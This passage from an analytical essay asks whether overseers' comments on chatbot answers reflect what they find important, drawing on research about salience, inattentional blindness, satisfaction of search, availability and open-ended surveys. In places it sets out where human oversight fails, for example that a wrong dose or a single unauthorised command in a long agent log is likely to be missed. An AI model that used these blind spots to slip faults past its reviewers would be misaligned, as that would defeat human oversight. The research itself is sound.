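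A listener that misreads the speaker may do worse than one that takes her literally. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) studies robots that learn from demonstrations. In one example, a robot has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed by watching a person cross a park. She stays on the pavement, which corresponds to an overseer not mentioning something. A person who is merely going somewhere might do that half the time even if grass is allowed, so a literal robot that starts from even odds puts the chance that grass is forbidden at two thirds. A teacher would have walked on the grass to show that it was allowed, so a robot that takes her for a teacher becomes certain that it is forbidden.

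Milli and Dragan prove a ranking of the four combinations. Write $U$ for the payoff that human and robot share, with the human first:

$$U(\text{teacher}, \text{pragmatic}) \ge U(\text{teacher}, \text{literal}) \ge U(\text{literal}, \text{literal}) \ge U(\text{literal}, \text{pragmatic})$$

The two outer inequalities hold because each robot responds as well as possible to the human it expects. The middle one holds because a teacher does at least as well as a literal human when a literal robot is watching. Mistaking an ordinary person for a teacher therefore ends at least as badly as the opposite mistake. The ranking isn't enough to decide which robot to build, since that depends on how many people are teaching and how large the differences are.

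In data that Ho, Littman and colleagues had collected from 60 people for an earlier study, the literal robot inferred the reward slightly, though not significantly, better than the pragmatic one, even from people who knew that a learner would watch them. Only 70 per cent of those people fitted the model of a teacher better than that of someone just pursuing the goal. A mixture of the two models predicted their behaviour much better, but giving it to the pragmatic robot did not improve its inferences. Milli and Dragan also prove that a model can predict people better and still be worse for inferring what they want. It can gain accuracy on behaviour that had only one possible explanation anyway, and lose accuracy on ambiguous behaviour. Similarly, a model of overseers might predict complaints about length almost perfectly but be very poor at inferring whether an unmentioned overdose was overlooked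 or unimportant.

These results are in tension with the colour-and-shape game, where the pragmatic learner won by eight points. The most likely explanation is that messages in that game were only meant to teach, whereas the people Ho and colleagues studied were also earning points from their own moves. Written comments are more like the messages. But a tired overseer who has missed the eleventh paragraph is not teaching anyone about doses, whatever she intends. The literal reading is safer for the features she missed, since it counts her complaint about length and concludes nothing from her silence about the rest.

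More explicit speakers would also help. Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024), in *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*, simulated listeners who learn word meanings from speakers describing coloured shapes. When the speakers spelled out more, accuracy rose from 79.1 to 80.7 per cent for literal listeners and from 83.2 to 84.8 per cent for pragmatic ones. However, the simulated speakers have access to every feature of every picture, so they never leave something out because they failed to see it.

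## What overseers notice

An overseer can't comment on a fault she doesn't notice, however much it matters to her. Researchers have rarely measured how often people notice faults in chatbot answers, but psychologists and radiologists have measured for decades what people notice when they search pictures and scans. Their results support the first premise, that when two features are equally important, overseers more often mention the more salient one. The results are more mixed on the second premise, that salience and importance diverge often enough to matter.

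### What makes something stand out

Some things catch the eye whatever the viewer is looking for. Itti and Koch (2001), in *Computational Modelling of Visual Attention*, give the example of a red dinner jacket among black tuxedos. The jacket stands out because of its surroundings, and wouldn't stand out in a room full of red jackets.

Itti, Koch and Niebur (1998), in *A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis*, turned this idea into a program. It takes a colour image and computes a *saliency map*, which gives each location a number for how much it stands out. The program first makes copies of the image at nine scales, each half as wide and half as high as the one before. Subtracting a coarse copy from a fine one picks out the places that differ from their surroundings. For brightness $I$, the result is

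$$\mathcal{I}(c, s) = |I(c) \ominus I(s)|, \qquad c \in \{2,3,4\},\quad s \in \{c+3,\ c+4\}.$$

Here $c$ is the fine scale, $s$ is the coarse one, and $\ominus$ means enlarging the coarse copy to match the fine one and subtracting point by point. This gives six maps for brightness. The program makes 12 more for colour contrast and 24 for edge orientation.

A map with one striking spot could get lost among maps that are busy everywhere. The program therefore rescales each map to run from 0 to a fixed maximum $M$, finds the average $\bar m$ of its other local peaks, and multiplies the whole map by $(M - \bar m)^2$. If $M = 1$, a map whose other peaks average 0.1 keeps 81 per cent of its strength, while one whose other peaks average 0.9 keeps 1 per cent. The program then adds up the maps for brightness, colour and orientation separately, applies the same step, written $N$, to each total, and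 averages them:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[N(\bar{\mathcal{I}}) + N(\bar{\mathcal{C}}) + N(\bar{\mathcal{O}})\big]$$

Attention goes to the highest point of $S$. The program then suppresses that point for half a second to a second, so that attention can move to the next highest.

If the painkiller answer were on the screen, a bold heading or a red warning box would score high. The decimal point would not, because the page is full of other small dark marks. The map would be almost the same whether the dose was 5.0 ml or 50 ml.

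In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) come close to testing the first premise directly. They asked 60 people to search photographs of forests and jungles for "ghosts", which were semi-transparent faces, and to click on every one they found. Each face was therefore equally important to the task. The researchers placed some faces where the background looked much like them and others where it didn't. In scenes with a single face, people found 95.0 per cent of the conspicuous faces and 58.3 per cent of the less conspicuous ones. Since clicking takes almost no effort, nearly all of that gap must come from what people noticed and very little from what they chose to report.

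### What the viewer is looking for

People can also direct their attention deliberately. Itti and Koch estimate that stimulus-driven attention takes 25 to 50 milliseconds per item, while directing attention to suit a task takes 200 milliseconds or more and requires effort. Both kinds operate at once, but a saliency map describes only the stimulus-driven kind.

The best evidence that people usually attend to what is useful to them comes from people describing pictures aloud. Henderson, Hayes and colleagues (2018), in *Meaning Guides Attention during Real-World Scene Description*, showed people 30 photographs for 30 seconds each and tracked their eyes as they talked. The researchers compared where people looked with a saliency map and a *meaning map* of each scene. To make the meaning maps, they cut the photographs into small overlapping circles and had other people rate how meaningful each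 circle was without seeing the rest of the scene.

In two experiments, the meaning maps accounted for 46 and 47 per cent of the variation in where people looked, and the saliency maps for 34 and 35 per cent. The two maps overlap because meaningful things also tend to stand out. Meaning explained 17 and 15 per cent of the variation beyond what salience explained, while salience explained only 4 and 3 per cent beyond meaning. Meaning's advantage was largest for the first place people looked, so people don't look at bright things first and meaningful things later. *Meaning and Attentional Guidance in Scenes* reports the same pattern for people who expected to be asked about their memory of a scene or about its beauty.

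This is a problem for the second premise. People describing a picture choose what to mention, as overseers do, and they plan their speech in short phrases as their eyes move. If they look at meaningful things, they presumably mention meaningful things too, although Henderson and colleagues analysed where people looked, not which objects they named.

However, Pedziwiatr and colleagues objected that meaning maps don't register whether an object fits its scene, and that they predict gaze no better than a saliency model trained on human eye movements. Henderson, Hayes and colleagues (2021), in *Meaning maps capture the density of local semantic features in scenes*, replied that a map can capture meaning without capturing whether objects fit their scene. The reply seems right, but overseers need to notice what doesn't fit, because that is often what an error in a chatbot's answer is. Raters who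 saw the dose by itself would find it equally meaningful with the decimal point in the right or the wrong place. So these experiments give a reason to expect the overseer to look at the dosing paragraph, but not to expect her to notice that the dose is wrong.

People can also look straight at something and not see it, which psychologists call *inattentional blindness*. Drew, Võ and Wolfe gave 24 experienced radiologists five CT scans each and asked them to find lung nodules. Each scan had 100 to 500 images and about ten nodules. In the last scan, the researchers faded a picture of a gorilla in and out over five images, close to a nodule. The gorilla was 48 times the size of an average nodule. As *Error and discrepancy in radiology* recounts, 20 of the 24 did not report it. The radiologists had spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that showed it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of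 the 20 had looked directly at it.

A gorilla has no bearing on lung cancer, and the radiologists did their job by looking for small bright spots and ignoring a large dark shape, so the result doesn't prove that experts overlook what matters. An article in National Geographic argues that this selective blindness is what makes expert radiologists useful. The result also counts against a crude version of the first premise, in which people always mention the biggest thing in view.

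Inattentional blindness does harm when the unexpected thing matters. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* identifies five radiology papers on the subject, in which the unexpected objects include clinically important findings such as a large breast mass. *How did I miss that?* reports a laboratory version in which people searched for specific targets and for anything in a broad category at the same time. They missed 4 per cent of the specific targets and 35 per cent of the category targets. An overseer told to check that an answer is in English and has nothing wrong with it is also searching for one specific target and one extremely broad category.

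Training can make important things salient. In *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention*, researchers briefly showed people a chest image before an unrelated detection task. A nodule on one side of the image shifted radiologists' attention but not laypeople's. However, when the radiologists' task was to detect nodules in the briefly shown images, their accuracy was only 64 per cent.

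People lose this advantage outside their own subject. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) reports that computer engineering students most often caught AI errors in coding and technical topics, which they knew well. But they could only report errors they had caught, and they may have used AI mostly for coding. The same paper gives firmer figures for medical trainees, who were 55 per cent accurate at detecting AI errors overall and 44.2 per cent on complex clinical material.

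### After the first fault

The overseer who wrote "Far too long" had found a fault, and finding one fault can make people worse at finding others. Radiologists call this *satisfaction of search*. According to *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021), it can account for up to a third of some types of error in reading scans.

Hollingworth and colleagues measured this by making three versions of each forest scene: one with a conspicuous face and a faint face, one with only the conspicuous face, and one with only the faint face. They also gave a shorter version of the test to 18 radiologists. The figures are the percentages of faces people found.

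| Participants | Conspicuous face alone | Faint face alone | Faint face with a conspicuous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 laypeople | 95.0 | 58.3 | 48.1 |
| 18 radiologists | 96.3 | 68.5 | 50.0 |

Some of these misses happened because people stopped looking. When laypeople found the conspicuous face but missed the faint one, they searched for 12.8 seconds, compared with 16.5 seconds when they missed a faint face that was the only one in the scene. Those who tended to keep searching after finding a face also found more of the faint ones ($r = 0.54$). The time limit averaged 30 seconds per scene, which probably encouraged participants to stop early. Overseers who earn a fixed amount per answer have a similar incentive.

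But stopping early can't explain every miss. In one earlier study, radiologists searched scans with two abnormalities for as long as scans with one. Adamo and colleagues describe two other explanations, both with some experimental support. People who have found one target may go on looking for similar ones, or the first target may use up attention and memory they need to find the next. In the painkiller answer, an overseer who stops early never reaches the eleventh paragraph, while one who is looking for faults like the one already found reads it and notices only that it is wordy.

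Researchers have sometimes exaggerated the effect. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, point out that the common calculation counts only trials on which people found the conspicuous target first. It leaves out trials on which they found the other target first, when that target was probably easy to see. When Becker and colleagues corrected for this in two of their own data sets, the modest effects were no longer significant. Hollingworth and colleagues applied the same correction, and laypeople still found only 46.2 per cent of the faint faces, where 55.4 per cent would be expected. The mixed searches in *How did I miss that?* gave no strong evidence of the effect. The effect seems to be real but moderate, and it doesn't occur in every task.

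Even a moderate effect is a problem for methods that learn from silence. Suppose overseers report every important fault they notice and never report one that isn't there. With the laypeople's figures, silence about a faint fault multiplies the odds that it exists by 0.42 if there was nothing else to find, and by 0.52 if there was an obvious fault too. An overseer's silence about other faults is therefore weaker evidence that they are absent when the answer has an obvious one. Peng and colleagues' swapping rule doesn't account for this.

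### When salience changes the judgement itself

If the overseer has missed the decimal point, someone can point it out to her, but salience can also influence people who have missed nothing. In 1975 the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Susan Fiske had people watch a scripted conversation between two men. From their seats, some observers could see both men's faces and others could see only one. When asked questions such as who had taken the lead, those who could see both faces thought the men equally influential, while those who could see only one man's face thought he was more influential.

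This bias is harder to correct than an oversight. A developer who suspects that comments follow salience might ignore them and ask overseers to rate the importance of each feature. That could work for the dose, but Taylor and Fiske asked their observers directly, and the answers were biased. Planting errors and counting how many the observers caught wouldn't have exposed the bias either. The researchers found it only because they could compare people in different seats.

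*Illusory Causation* reports four studies of why this happens, which support the idea that people's literal point of view affects how they first take in information. If so, telling an overseer to think harder about her rating won't help much, because she will be reasoning from information that is already skewed. *Structural models for the mediation of salience effects on attribution* (1982) attributes the effect partly to the attention that salient events attract and partly to relevant information people already have in memory.

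The same thing might happen to an overseer reviewing a team of AI agents if her screen shows one agent's messages in full and the others' in summary. She could give that agent too much of the credit or blame even if she overlooked nothing. This is only an analogy, but a developer could test it by changing which agent's messages appear in full.

The effect has limits. *Personal involvement and the robustness of perceptual salience effects* describes two experiments, with 146 students in total, that varied how visually prominent the people in a discussion were. Students with a personal stake in the issue weighed the arguments regardless of who was prominent. The researchers had expected these students to favor arguments that agreed with their own views, so involvement may replace one bias with another. Still, an overseer with a feverish child at home might be less swayed by salience than one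 judging her two-hundredth answer of the week.

Attention and judgement can also agree because what draws attention is informative. In *Attention and weight in person perception*, Fiske had students rate how likeable 16 people were from slides of their behaviour, and measured attention by how long the students chose to look at each slide. They looked longer at extreme or negative behaviour and also gave it more weight. Fiske had proposed that such behaviour is more informative about a person, in which case the students were attending to the right things. By the same logic, an overseer who did see a lethal dose would probably dwell on it and mark the answer down heavily.

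### Which parts of an AI answer people read

Two recent data sets record how people read chatbot answers while judging them. For the larger one, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (*Tracing How Annotators Think*, 2025) recruited 300 people online to compare ten pairs of answers each. The screen blurred the text except around the mouse pointer, so the pointer's path shows roughly what each person read.

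People rarely skipped words at the start of an answer but skipped more and more of them towards the end. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in the answer they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose. Overall, they paused on 55 per cent of the words. Some skipping is normal, because readers spend almost no time on words like "the", but that doesn't explain why the skipped words cluster near the end. The answers were short. The chosen ones averaged 142 words, no answer exceeded 338, and the researchers had left out the longest tenth of the examples. The painkiller answer has 900 words, so its eleventh paragraph would probably get even less attention.

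People who agreed about which answer was better had read about as much as people who disagreed (58 and 57 per cent of the words). De Langis and colleagues infer that skimming doesn't necessarily make the judgements worse, but say it could make people overlook relevant information. That risk deserves more weight than the inference, since three people who all stop reading at the same place may well agree.

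Reading something doesn't guarantee that it will affect an overseer's choice, either. In one of their examples, a user asks for flavourings to mix into beef patties, and one answer digresses into using mayonnaise as a weapon. The annotator lingered on that phrase but still chose that answer. The form offered four reasons for a choice, such as "More Helpful" and "More Concise", plus "Other", so a developer reading it would not learn that the annotator had noticed anything odd.

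In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements of 24 highly educated participants as they read answers. The answers averaged only 58 words, yet participants skipped 51 per cent of the words. They spent slightly longer per word on rejected answers than on preferred ones. This is compatible with the finding that people skip more of the answers they reject, because a reader can skip more words and dwell longer on the rest. The "rejected" and "preferred" labels came from the people who had judged the answers for the original data set, so the participants may not have shared those judgements.

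Neither team planted errors in the answers, so their data show what people read but not how many faults they missed. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) comes closer to measuring missed faults. Participants who had to tell AI-generated videos from real ones were right 66.4 per cent of the time. In one generated video of three balls, people who took it for real had looked more at areas outside the anomaly than people who recognised it as generated. They may have been fooled because they looked elsewhere, or people who spot an anomaly may keep looking at it. With face-swapped videos, viewers seem to look where the fault is. *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (2026) cites studies in which viewers concentrated on the mouth, which usually looks unnatural when such a face speaks.

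Developers can't fill the gap by asking people how carefully they read. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States, and many said they check AI output, for example against other online sources. Someone who does this may still skip the last third of an answer. Direct records of what people read are rare outside the laboratory, but *GAZEAIDE* (Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that uses a webcam to estimate which parts of a piece of code a developer looks at and for how long. De Langis and colleagues chose mouse tracking because they consider webcams too imprecise to follow the small eye movements of reading, but a webcam might still show that someone never scrolled to the eleventh paragraph.

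### Which oversight tasks to worry about

An overseer is likely to notice the faults that matter when she can take in the whole output at once and those faults change its overall meaning. Someone who asks for a picture of a child's birthday party and gets a funeral will notice. Checking whether a two-sentence reply answers the question is similar, since there are no later paragraphs to skip. Specialists looking for a familiar kind of fault are also fairly likely to spot it, unless it is faint. Radiologists are trained to look for important findings unrelated to the reason for the scan, according to *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*. Overseers could use checklists in a similar way.

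Overseers are much more likely to miss a serious fault when it is small, comes late in a long text and looks like everything around it. Examples include a wrong dose and a single unauthorised command in a long log of an AI agent's actions. Overseers are even more likely to miss such a fault if there is an obvious one near the top, or if they have been told to look for anything wrong. In these tasks salience and importance can differ greatly, even if they agree in most of the outputs overseers see.

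In code review, a missing function is easy to notice because the program won't run, but a condition that is wrong only for one rare input looks like any other line. Expectations also affect what reviewers notice. *GazeCopilot* (2025) cites a study by Tang and colleagues in which developers who didn't know that a language model was involved were more likely to overlook flaws in the logic. Overseers of AI systems do know, which should help, but an overseer who has just approved fifty correct functions may expect the next one to be correct and read it less carefully.

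## What comes to mind, compared with what people later call important

Some faults are omissions, which an overseer can miss even when reading carefully. The painkiller answer includes no question about the child's weight and no maximum number of doses per day. Someone could read all 900 words closely and miss both gaps, because she would have to remember that a good answer covers these things. She also relies on memory when she writes her comment, since she has to recall what bothered her several minutes earlier. The first two premises therefore need a test for memory as well as for attention. Do people more often mention what comes to mind easily, and how far is that from what they would call important if someone reminded them of the rest?

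### Ease of recall

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, called this the *availability heuristic*. Someone might estimate the divorce rate in her town by thinking of divorced people she knows. This usually works, because people recall common things more easily than rare ones. But some things are easy to recall for reasons unrelated to how common they are.

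In one of Tversky and Kahneman's ten studies, people listened to a recording of 39 names. Nineteen belonged to very famous people of one sex, such as Richard Nixon, and twenty to less famous people of the other. Listeners asked to write down the names recalled 65 per cent of the very famous ones and 42 per cent of the others. A separate group of 99 judged whether the recording contained more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names.

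The recall figures support the first premise. Every name counted equally towards the task, so the listeners had no reason to leave out the less famous ones except that they were harder to remember. The gap of 23 percentage points is smaller than the 37 points that Hollingworth and colleagues found between conspicuous and faint faces, but it is in the same direction.

If a developer asked overseers at the end of a shift which faults they had seen most often, the overseers would probably overestimate how often the memorable ones occurred. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that students and members of the League of Women Voters judged homicide to be about as common a cause of death as stroke, although stroke killed about 11 times as many people. Their estimates closely followed how many deaths of each kind newspapers had reported, even after the researchers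 allowed for the true death rates.

Warning people about the bias may not help. In *Judged frequency of lethal events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues told participants to avoid it, and they couldn't. Tversky and Kahneman found that paying people for correct answers didn't help either. Letters such as K and R are more common in third place in English words than at the start, but most of their participants thought the opposite, because words are easier to find in memory by their first letter.

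### Missing branches

If something doesn't come to mind, people may also not notice that anything is missing. Slovic and colleagues tested this with a *fault tree*, a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes. Their tree showed why a car might not start. The full version had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Participants estimated what share of failures belonged under each branch.

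Other participants saw a diagram with three of the six branches removed. If they had noticed what was missing, they would have added the missing branches' whole share to "other". The figures are percentages of all failures.

| Participants and missing branches | "Other" with the full diagram | "Other" with branches missing | What "other" should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8 | 14.0 | 46.8 |
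| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8 | 22.7 | 61.1 |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0 | 21.5 | 44.1 |

The students moved only 16 per cent of the missing share to "other" in one version and 28 per cent in the other. They gave most of the rest to the branches they could see. The mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, moved 41 per cent for the same diagram on which the students moved 16 per cent. Their knowledge therefore seems to have helped, though Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as laypeople. There were only 29 mechanics in total, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports a similar result. People who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully.

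Memory may not be the whole explanation. The instructions said that the diagram showed "major deficiencies", so a student who knew little about cars could reasonably infer that it included the main causes. This explanation is less convincing for the mechanics, who presumably knew that ignition trouble is common, since their colleagues with the full diagram blamed it for a quarter of all failures.

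The consequence for a developer is much the same whichever explanation is right. Suppose a feedback form offers "too long", "off topic", "rude" and "other". If overseers rarely tick "other", the developer may conclude that the list covers nearly everything. That conclusion could be wrong, because the students rarely chose "other" even when half the diagram was missing.

### Objectives people forget they have

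In the fault-tree experiment, people estimated facts about cars. But an overseer's comments are supposed to reflect her own values, which we might expect her to know better. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) tested whether people can list what matters to them in their own decisions.

Participants first wrote down every objective they considered relevant to the decision. They then ticked all the relevant objectives on a master list of about thirty, and matched the ones they had written to the ones they had ticked. Any ticked objective without a match was one they recognised as relevant but hadn't thought of. Finally, they ranked or rated the objectives by importance.

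The participants were business students. The first two studies were about choosing an MBA programme, a decision they had all recently faced. In the third, the students were then choosing a summer internship. They had a week to think about their objectives, received a reminder halfway through, and could ask other people for ideas.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable participants | 62 | 70 | 28 |
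| Relevant objectives they thought of themselves (average) | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Relevant objectives they recognised only on the master list (average) | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Participants who missed at least one of their own top five | 71% | 79% | not reported |

In all three studies, people thought of only about half of the objectives they later called relevant. The extra week in study 3 doesn't seem to have helped, but the comparison is rough because the decision and the people were different.

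Participants forgot objectives that mattered to them. Ten per cent of participants in study 1 and 35 per cent in study 2 failed to think of the objective they then ranked first. In study 3, participants rated every relevant objective from 1 to 9. The objectives they had thought of averaged 7.4, and those they had only recognised averaged 6.8.

To check whether participants were rating everything highly without thinking, Bond and colleagues added a bogus objective, "allows me to mentor other employees", to the ratings in study 3. Nobody had mentioned it and it wasn't on the master list, and its average rating was 2.9. As a baseline, they also included an objective from the master list that only five participants had ticked, "helps me improve my communication skills", which averaged 4.7. The forgotten objectives were much closer in importance to the remembered ones than to this baseline.

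Another worry was that people who had just matched the two lists would know which objectives they had forgotten, and might rank these low to appear competent or high because there were so many of them. So in study 2 the researchers waited about a week before emailing participants their ten most important objectives to rank. The forgotten objectives had an average rank of 5.8 and the remembered ones 5.1, with 1 being the most important.

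There is some evidence against laziness as the main cause, although it is a more obvious explanation because listing objectives is tedious. If laziness were the main cause, the people who wrote the shortest lists should have recognised the most new objectives. In study 1, the correlation between the number listed and the number of new objectives recognised was slightly positive ($r = 0.18$, not significant). A lazy participant might also tick few boxes, so this isn't decisive. But the students in study 3 were choosing a real internship, with their careers at stake, and they forgot roughly as much.

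The matching step probably overstated how much people had thought of on their own. One participant matched "provides an enjoyable environment" to "helps me make good networking contacts", and the researchers counted networking as something she had thought of.

Keeney had found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. In the 1990s he interviewed 12 executives about what a new software company, Seagate Software, should aim for. He prompted them with categories such as customers and shareholders, then sent each of them a written list to correct. Together they produced 39 specific objectives, and they later agreed that these described what the company wanted. On average, each executive had named 36 per cent of them, and only one had named more than half. The true share may be even lower, because any objective that all 12 forgot wouldn't be among the 39.

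### What a mention is worth in these data

Bond and colleagues emphasise what people forgot, but their figures also show that people were more likely to remember what mattered most. In study 1, participants' top five included an average of 1.4 objectives that they had recognised but not thought of themselves, so they had thought of about 3.6 of the five. They thought of 6.0 objectives in total, so the remaining 2.4 came from the other 8.6 they considered relevant. Participants therefore thought of 72 per cent of their top five and 28 per cent of the rest, making them about 2.6 times as likely to name a top-five objective as another relevant one.

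This ratio leaves out the objectives people listed that didn't match anything on the master list, an average of 1.8 per person. Counting these as named raises the share outside the top five to 4.2 out of 10.4, or 40 per cent, and lowers the ratio to about 1.8. Both ratios are calculated from group averages and may not hold for any individual participant.

So mention is weak evidence of importance. A relevant objective that a participant named had about a 60 per cent chance of being in her top five, or 46 per cent if unmatched objectives are counted, compared with 18 per cent for one she forgot. A learner that ranked her objectives by whether she mentioned them would make many mistakes, though fewer than one that guessed.

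The finding that 71 per cent of people missed at least one of their top five is consistent with this, although it sounds worse. Someone who remembers each objective independently with a probability of 0.72 will remember all five about 19 per cent of the time, because $0.72^5 \approx 0.19$.

Mention is a better guide to whether something matters at all than to how much it matters. Participants in study 1 left about 14 of the 28 objectives on the master list unticked. If these count too, people named only 2.4 of the 23 objectives outside their top five, and the ratio rises to about 7. This somewhat overstates how well mention works, since the procedure treated every unticked objective as unnamed. Still, if an overseer mentions something, it probably matters to her to some degree. But a reward model also needs the relative weight of two features that both matter, and mention is a poor guide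 to that.

Bond and colleagues didn't measure salience. Salary may come to mind early partly because people talk about it so often, so some of the ratio of 2.6 may reflect what a developer could have guessed without asking. To learn how much a mention adds to that guess, the developer would need to compare objectives that come to mind equally easily, as the likelihood ratio for mention requires.

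People's rankings of importance are noisy, which makes what they mention look like a worse guide to importance than it is. This may partly explain why so many more people failed to mention their top objective in study 2 than in study 1. Bond and colleagues suggest that the delay in study 2 removed a bias in favour of remembered objectives. But someone who ranks ten objectives by email a week later may also put a different one first because she feels differently that day.

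### Ratings made with a list in view

A master list may also be a poor standard because seeing an objective on it directs attention to that objective, and things can seem more important while people are thinking about them. If so, the forgotten objectives may have been unimportant until the researchers brought them up.

In *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, Schkade and Kahneman (1998) describe the *focusing illusion*, in which people who judge a whole while attending to one part of it give that part too much weight. They cite a study that asked students how happy they were and how many dates they had had in the past month. The correlation between the answers was .12 when the happiness question came first and .66 when the dating question came first.

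In their own study, 1,993 students at universities in California and the Midwest rated their satisfaction with life from −5 to +5, or predicted the rating of a student like themselves at another university. After adjustment for demographic differences, students in the two regions were equally satisfied, but both groups predicted that Californians would be happier, by 0.57 and 0.64 points. Californians were much happier with their weather, but the students overestimated how much the weather would matter to someone who lived there and also had exams, friends and money to think about.

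The students also rated climate as more important to the well-being of someone in the other region than to that of someone in their own (3.28 against 3.06 on a five-point scale). Thinking about the difference between the regions had apparently made climate seem more important. An overseer who sees "tone" on a list might likewise decide that tone matters a lot.

I don't think seeing objectives on a list inflated their ratings enough to explain most of what Bond and colleagues found. The students' importance ratings moved by only 0.22 points. In the internship study, participants had seen the baseline objective on the same master list as the forgotten ones, but they rated it about two points lower than those, so being on the list doesn't make every objective seem important. Participants in the first two studies also ranked objectives against each other, and inflating the importance of all of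 them equally wouldn't change their order.

The illusion also affects people who have no list. An overseer who has just scrolled through 900 words is thinking about length, and length probably seems more important to her then than it would an hour later. A judgement made while considering thirty objectives should therefore be a better guide to importance than one made while considering a single complaint. Schkade and Kahneman say that the illusion is less severe when people focus on things that are important, so a well-chosen list would distort judgement less than a long one full of trivia.

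### What open survey answers measure

Survey researchers have argued for decades about whether people mention what matters to them. Respondents answer an *open-ended question* in their own words, as they would in a comment box, and a *closed-ended question* by choosing from given options.

Geer (1988), in *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?*, used a set of American political surveys to examine the suspicion that open-ended questions mostly measure how articulate people are. Almost everyone answered such questions, and the few who didn't seemed uninterested in the particular question rather than unable to answer open-ended questions. Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, used an experiment to test whether the answers reflect people's important concerns. He concluded that, on balance, they do, and suggested that pollsters ask more open-ended questions.

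This is the best direct support in survey research for treating a mention as evidence of importance. It fits the finding that business students rarely listed objectives that didn't matter to them. But answers can reflect important concerns without including all of them or mentioning them in proportion to their importance.

Political scientist Christopher Wlezien has shown why the proportions can be wrong. For decades, pollsters have asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, and scholars have used the answers to measure how important each issue is to voters. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, objects that an issue can be important without being a problem. He writes the degree to which issue $j$ is an important problem for person $i$ as

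$$\text{IP}_{ij} = b_{ij}\,|S_{ij} - Q_j|^x.$$

Here $b_{ij}$ is the importance of the issue to that person, $S_{ij}$ is what she wants, and $Q_j$ is what she is getting. The exponent $x$ lets the effect of the gap between $S_{ij}$ and $Q_j$ be non-linear. When a pollster asks her for the most important problem, the person names the issue with the highest IP.

Suppose an overseer has room for one comment, and she gives the dose a weight of 5 and length a weight of 1. If the dose is off by 0.1 because of rounding and the length is off by 2, multiplying each error by its weight gives 0.5 for the dose and 2 for length. She will complain about length, and she'll be right to, although the dose is five times as important to her.

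Wlezien tested the idea on Gallup polls. Between 1973 and 2000, more people named the economy when economic indicators worsened, and more named foreign affairs when Americans disliked Russia more, which he used as a rough measure of threat. These patterns show that counts of mentions depend heavily on what is going wrong. They don't prove that the importance of these issues stayed the same, since a recession might also make people care more about the economy.

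What people mention also depends on what else is going wrong. Each person can usually name only one or two problems, so more people name the economy when there is peace abroad. Similarly, if a chatbot's developer fixed most of its dosing errors, overseers would write about length more often, without having changed their minds about how much either problem matters. A learner that counted mentions would treat this as increased concern about length.

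Rewording the question doesn't solve this. In *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, Jennings and Wlezien (2011) compared answers to the usual question about the most important *problem* with answers to a version about the most important *issue*. The answers were very similar and still mostly reflected what people saw as problems. The researchers concluded that an effective measure of importance "remains elusive". A developer who asks overseers for "the most important thing about this answer" should therefore expect them to say what is wrong with it.

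Some respondents may not be describing their own concerns. *Measuring issue salience in British elections* (Johns, 2010) distinguishes the issue that matters most to the respondent from the issue she thinks is at the top of the national agenda. In data from the 2005 election, people who weren't particularly knowledgeable often named issues that had been prominent in the campaign. Similarly, if the developer's instructions mention length three times and doses once, an overseer might repeat that emphasis in her feedback.

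Attention can also move away from an issue that hasn't improved. Good Authority, a website about political science, gives the example of an economic crisis or a pandemic that takes voters' minds off immigration. Their views on immigration may be just as strong as before, but they stop naming it.

Recent work in economics is more favourable to open-ended questions. In a column for VoxEU, Ferrario and Stantcheva describe two large surveys from 2019 that asked Americans for their "main considerations" about income and estate taxes. People mostly wrote about fairness and distribution (who gains and loses), and seldom about efficiency (such as whether taxes make people work less). Stantcheva had found in separate research that fairness and distribution also shape people's views on tax policy more than efficiency does, so what people mentioned matched what influenced their opinions.

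This is encouraging, but taxes are a favourable case. Politicians argue about them constantly, so most people have heard the main considerations many times and can recall them easily. Few overseers have heard a comparable debate about what makes medical advice from a chatbot good. Ferrario and Stantcheva distinguish considered views from the "gut reactions" of people who haven't thought about a topic. They value gut reactions because these show what a person will go on thinking if she doesn't reflect or learn more. A developer who wants to know what she would think after reflecting therefore has reason to be cautious. Ferrario and Stantcheva also recommend checking open answers against closed ones.

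Economists increasingly use open-ended answers to study what is on people's minds. Haaland, Roth and colleagues (2025) review this research in a paper they circulated earlier as "Measuring What Is Top of Mind". They list attention, recall and motives among the things researchers measure this way. Attention and recall are close to cognitive salience. An open-ended answer can measure very well what a respondent is thinking about but only roughly what matters to her.

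People's own ratings of an issue's importance can be unreliable too. In *New Measures of Issue Salience*, Niemi and Bartels tested questions from the 1980 American National Election Study that asked people how important different issues were to them. If the answers were accurate, voters should have given more weight to the issues they called important when they evaluated candidates, but the study found no sign that they did. So an objective that the business students forgot and later called important would not necessarily have changed their choice of school. Bond and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that forgetting objectives leads to worse decisions.

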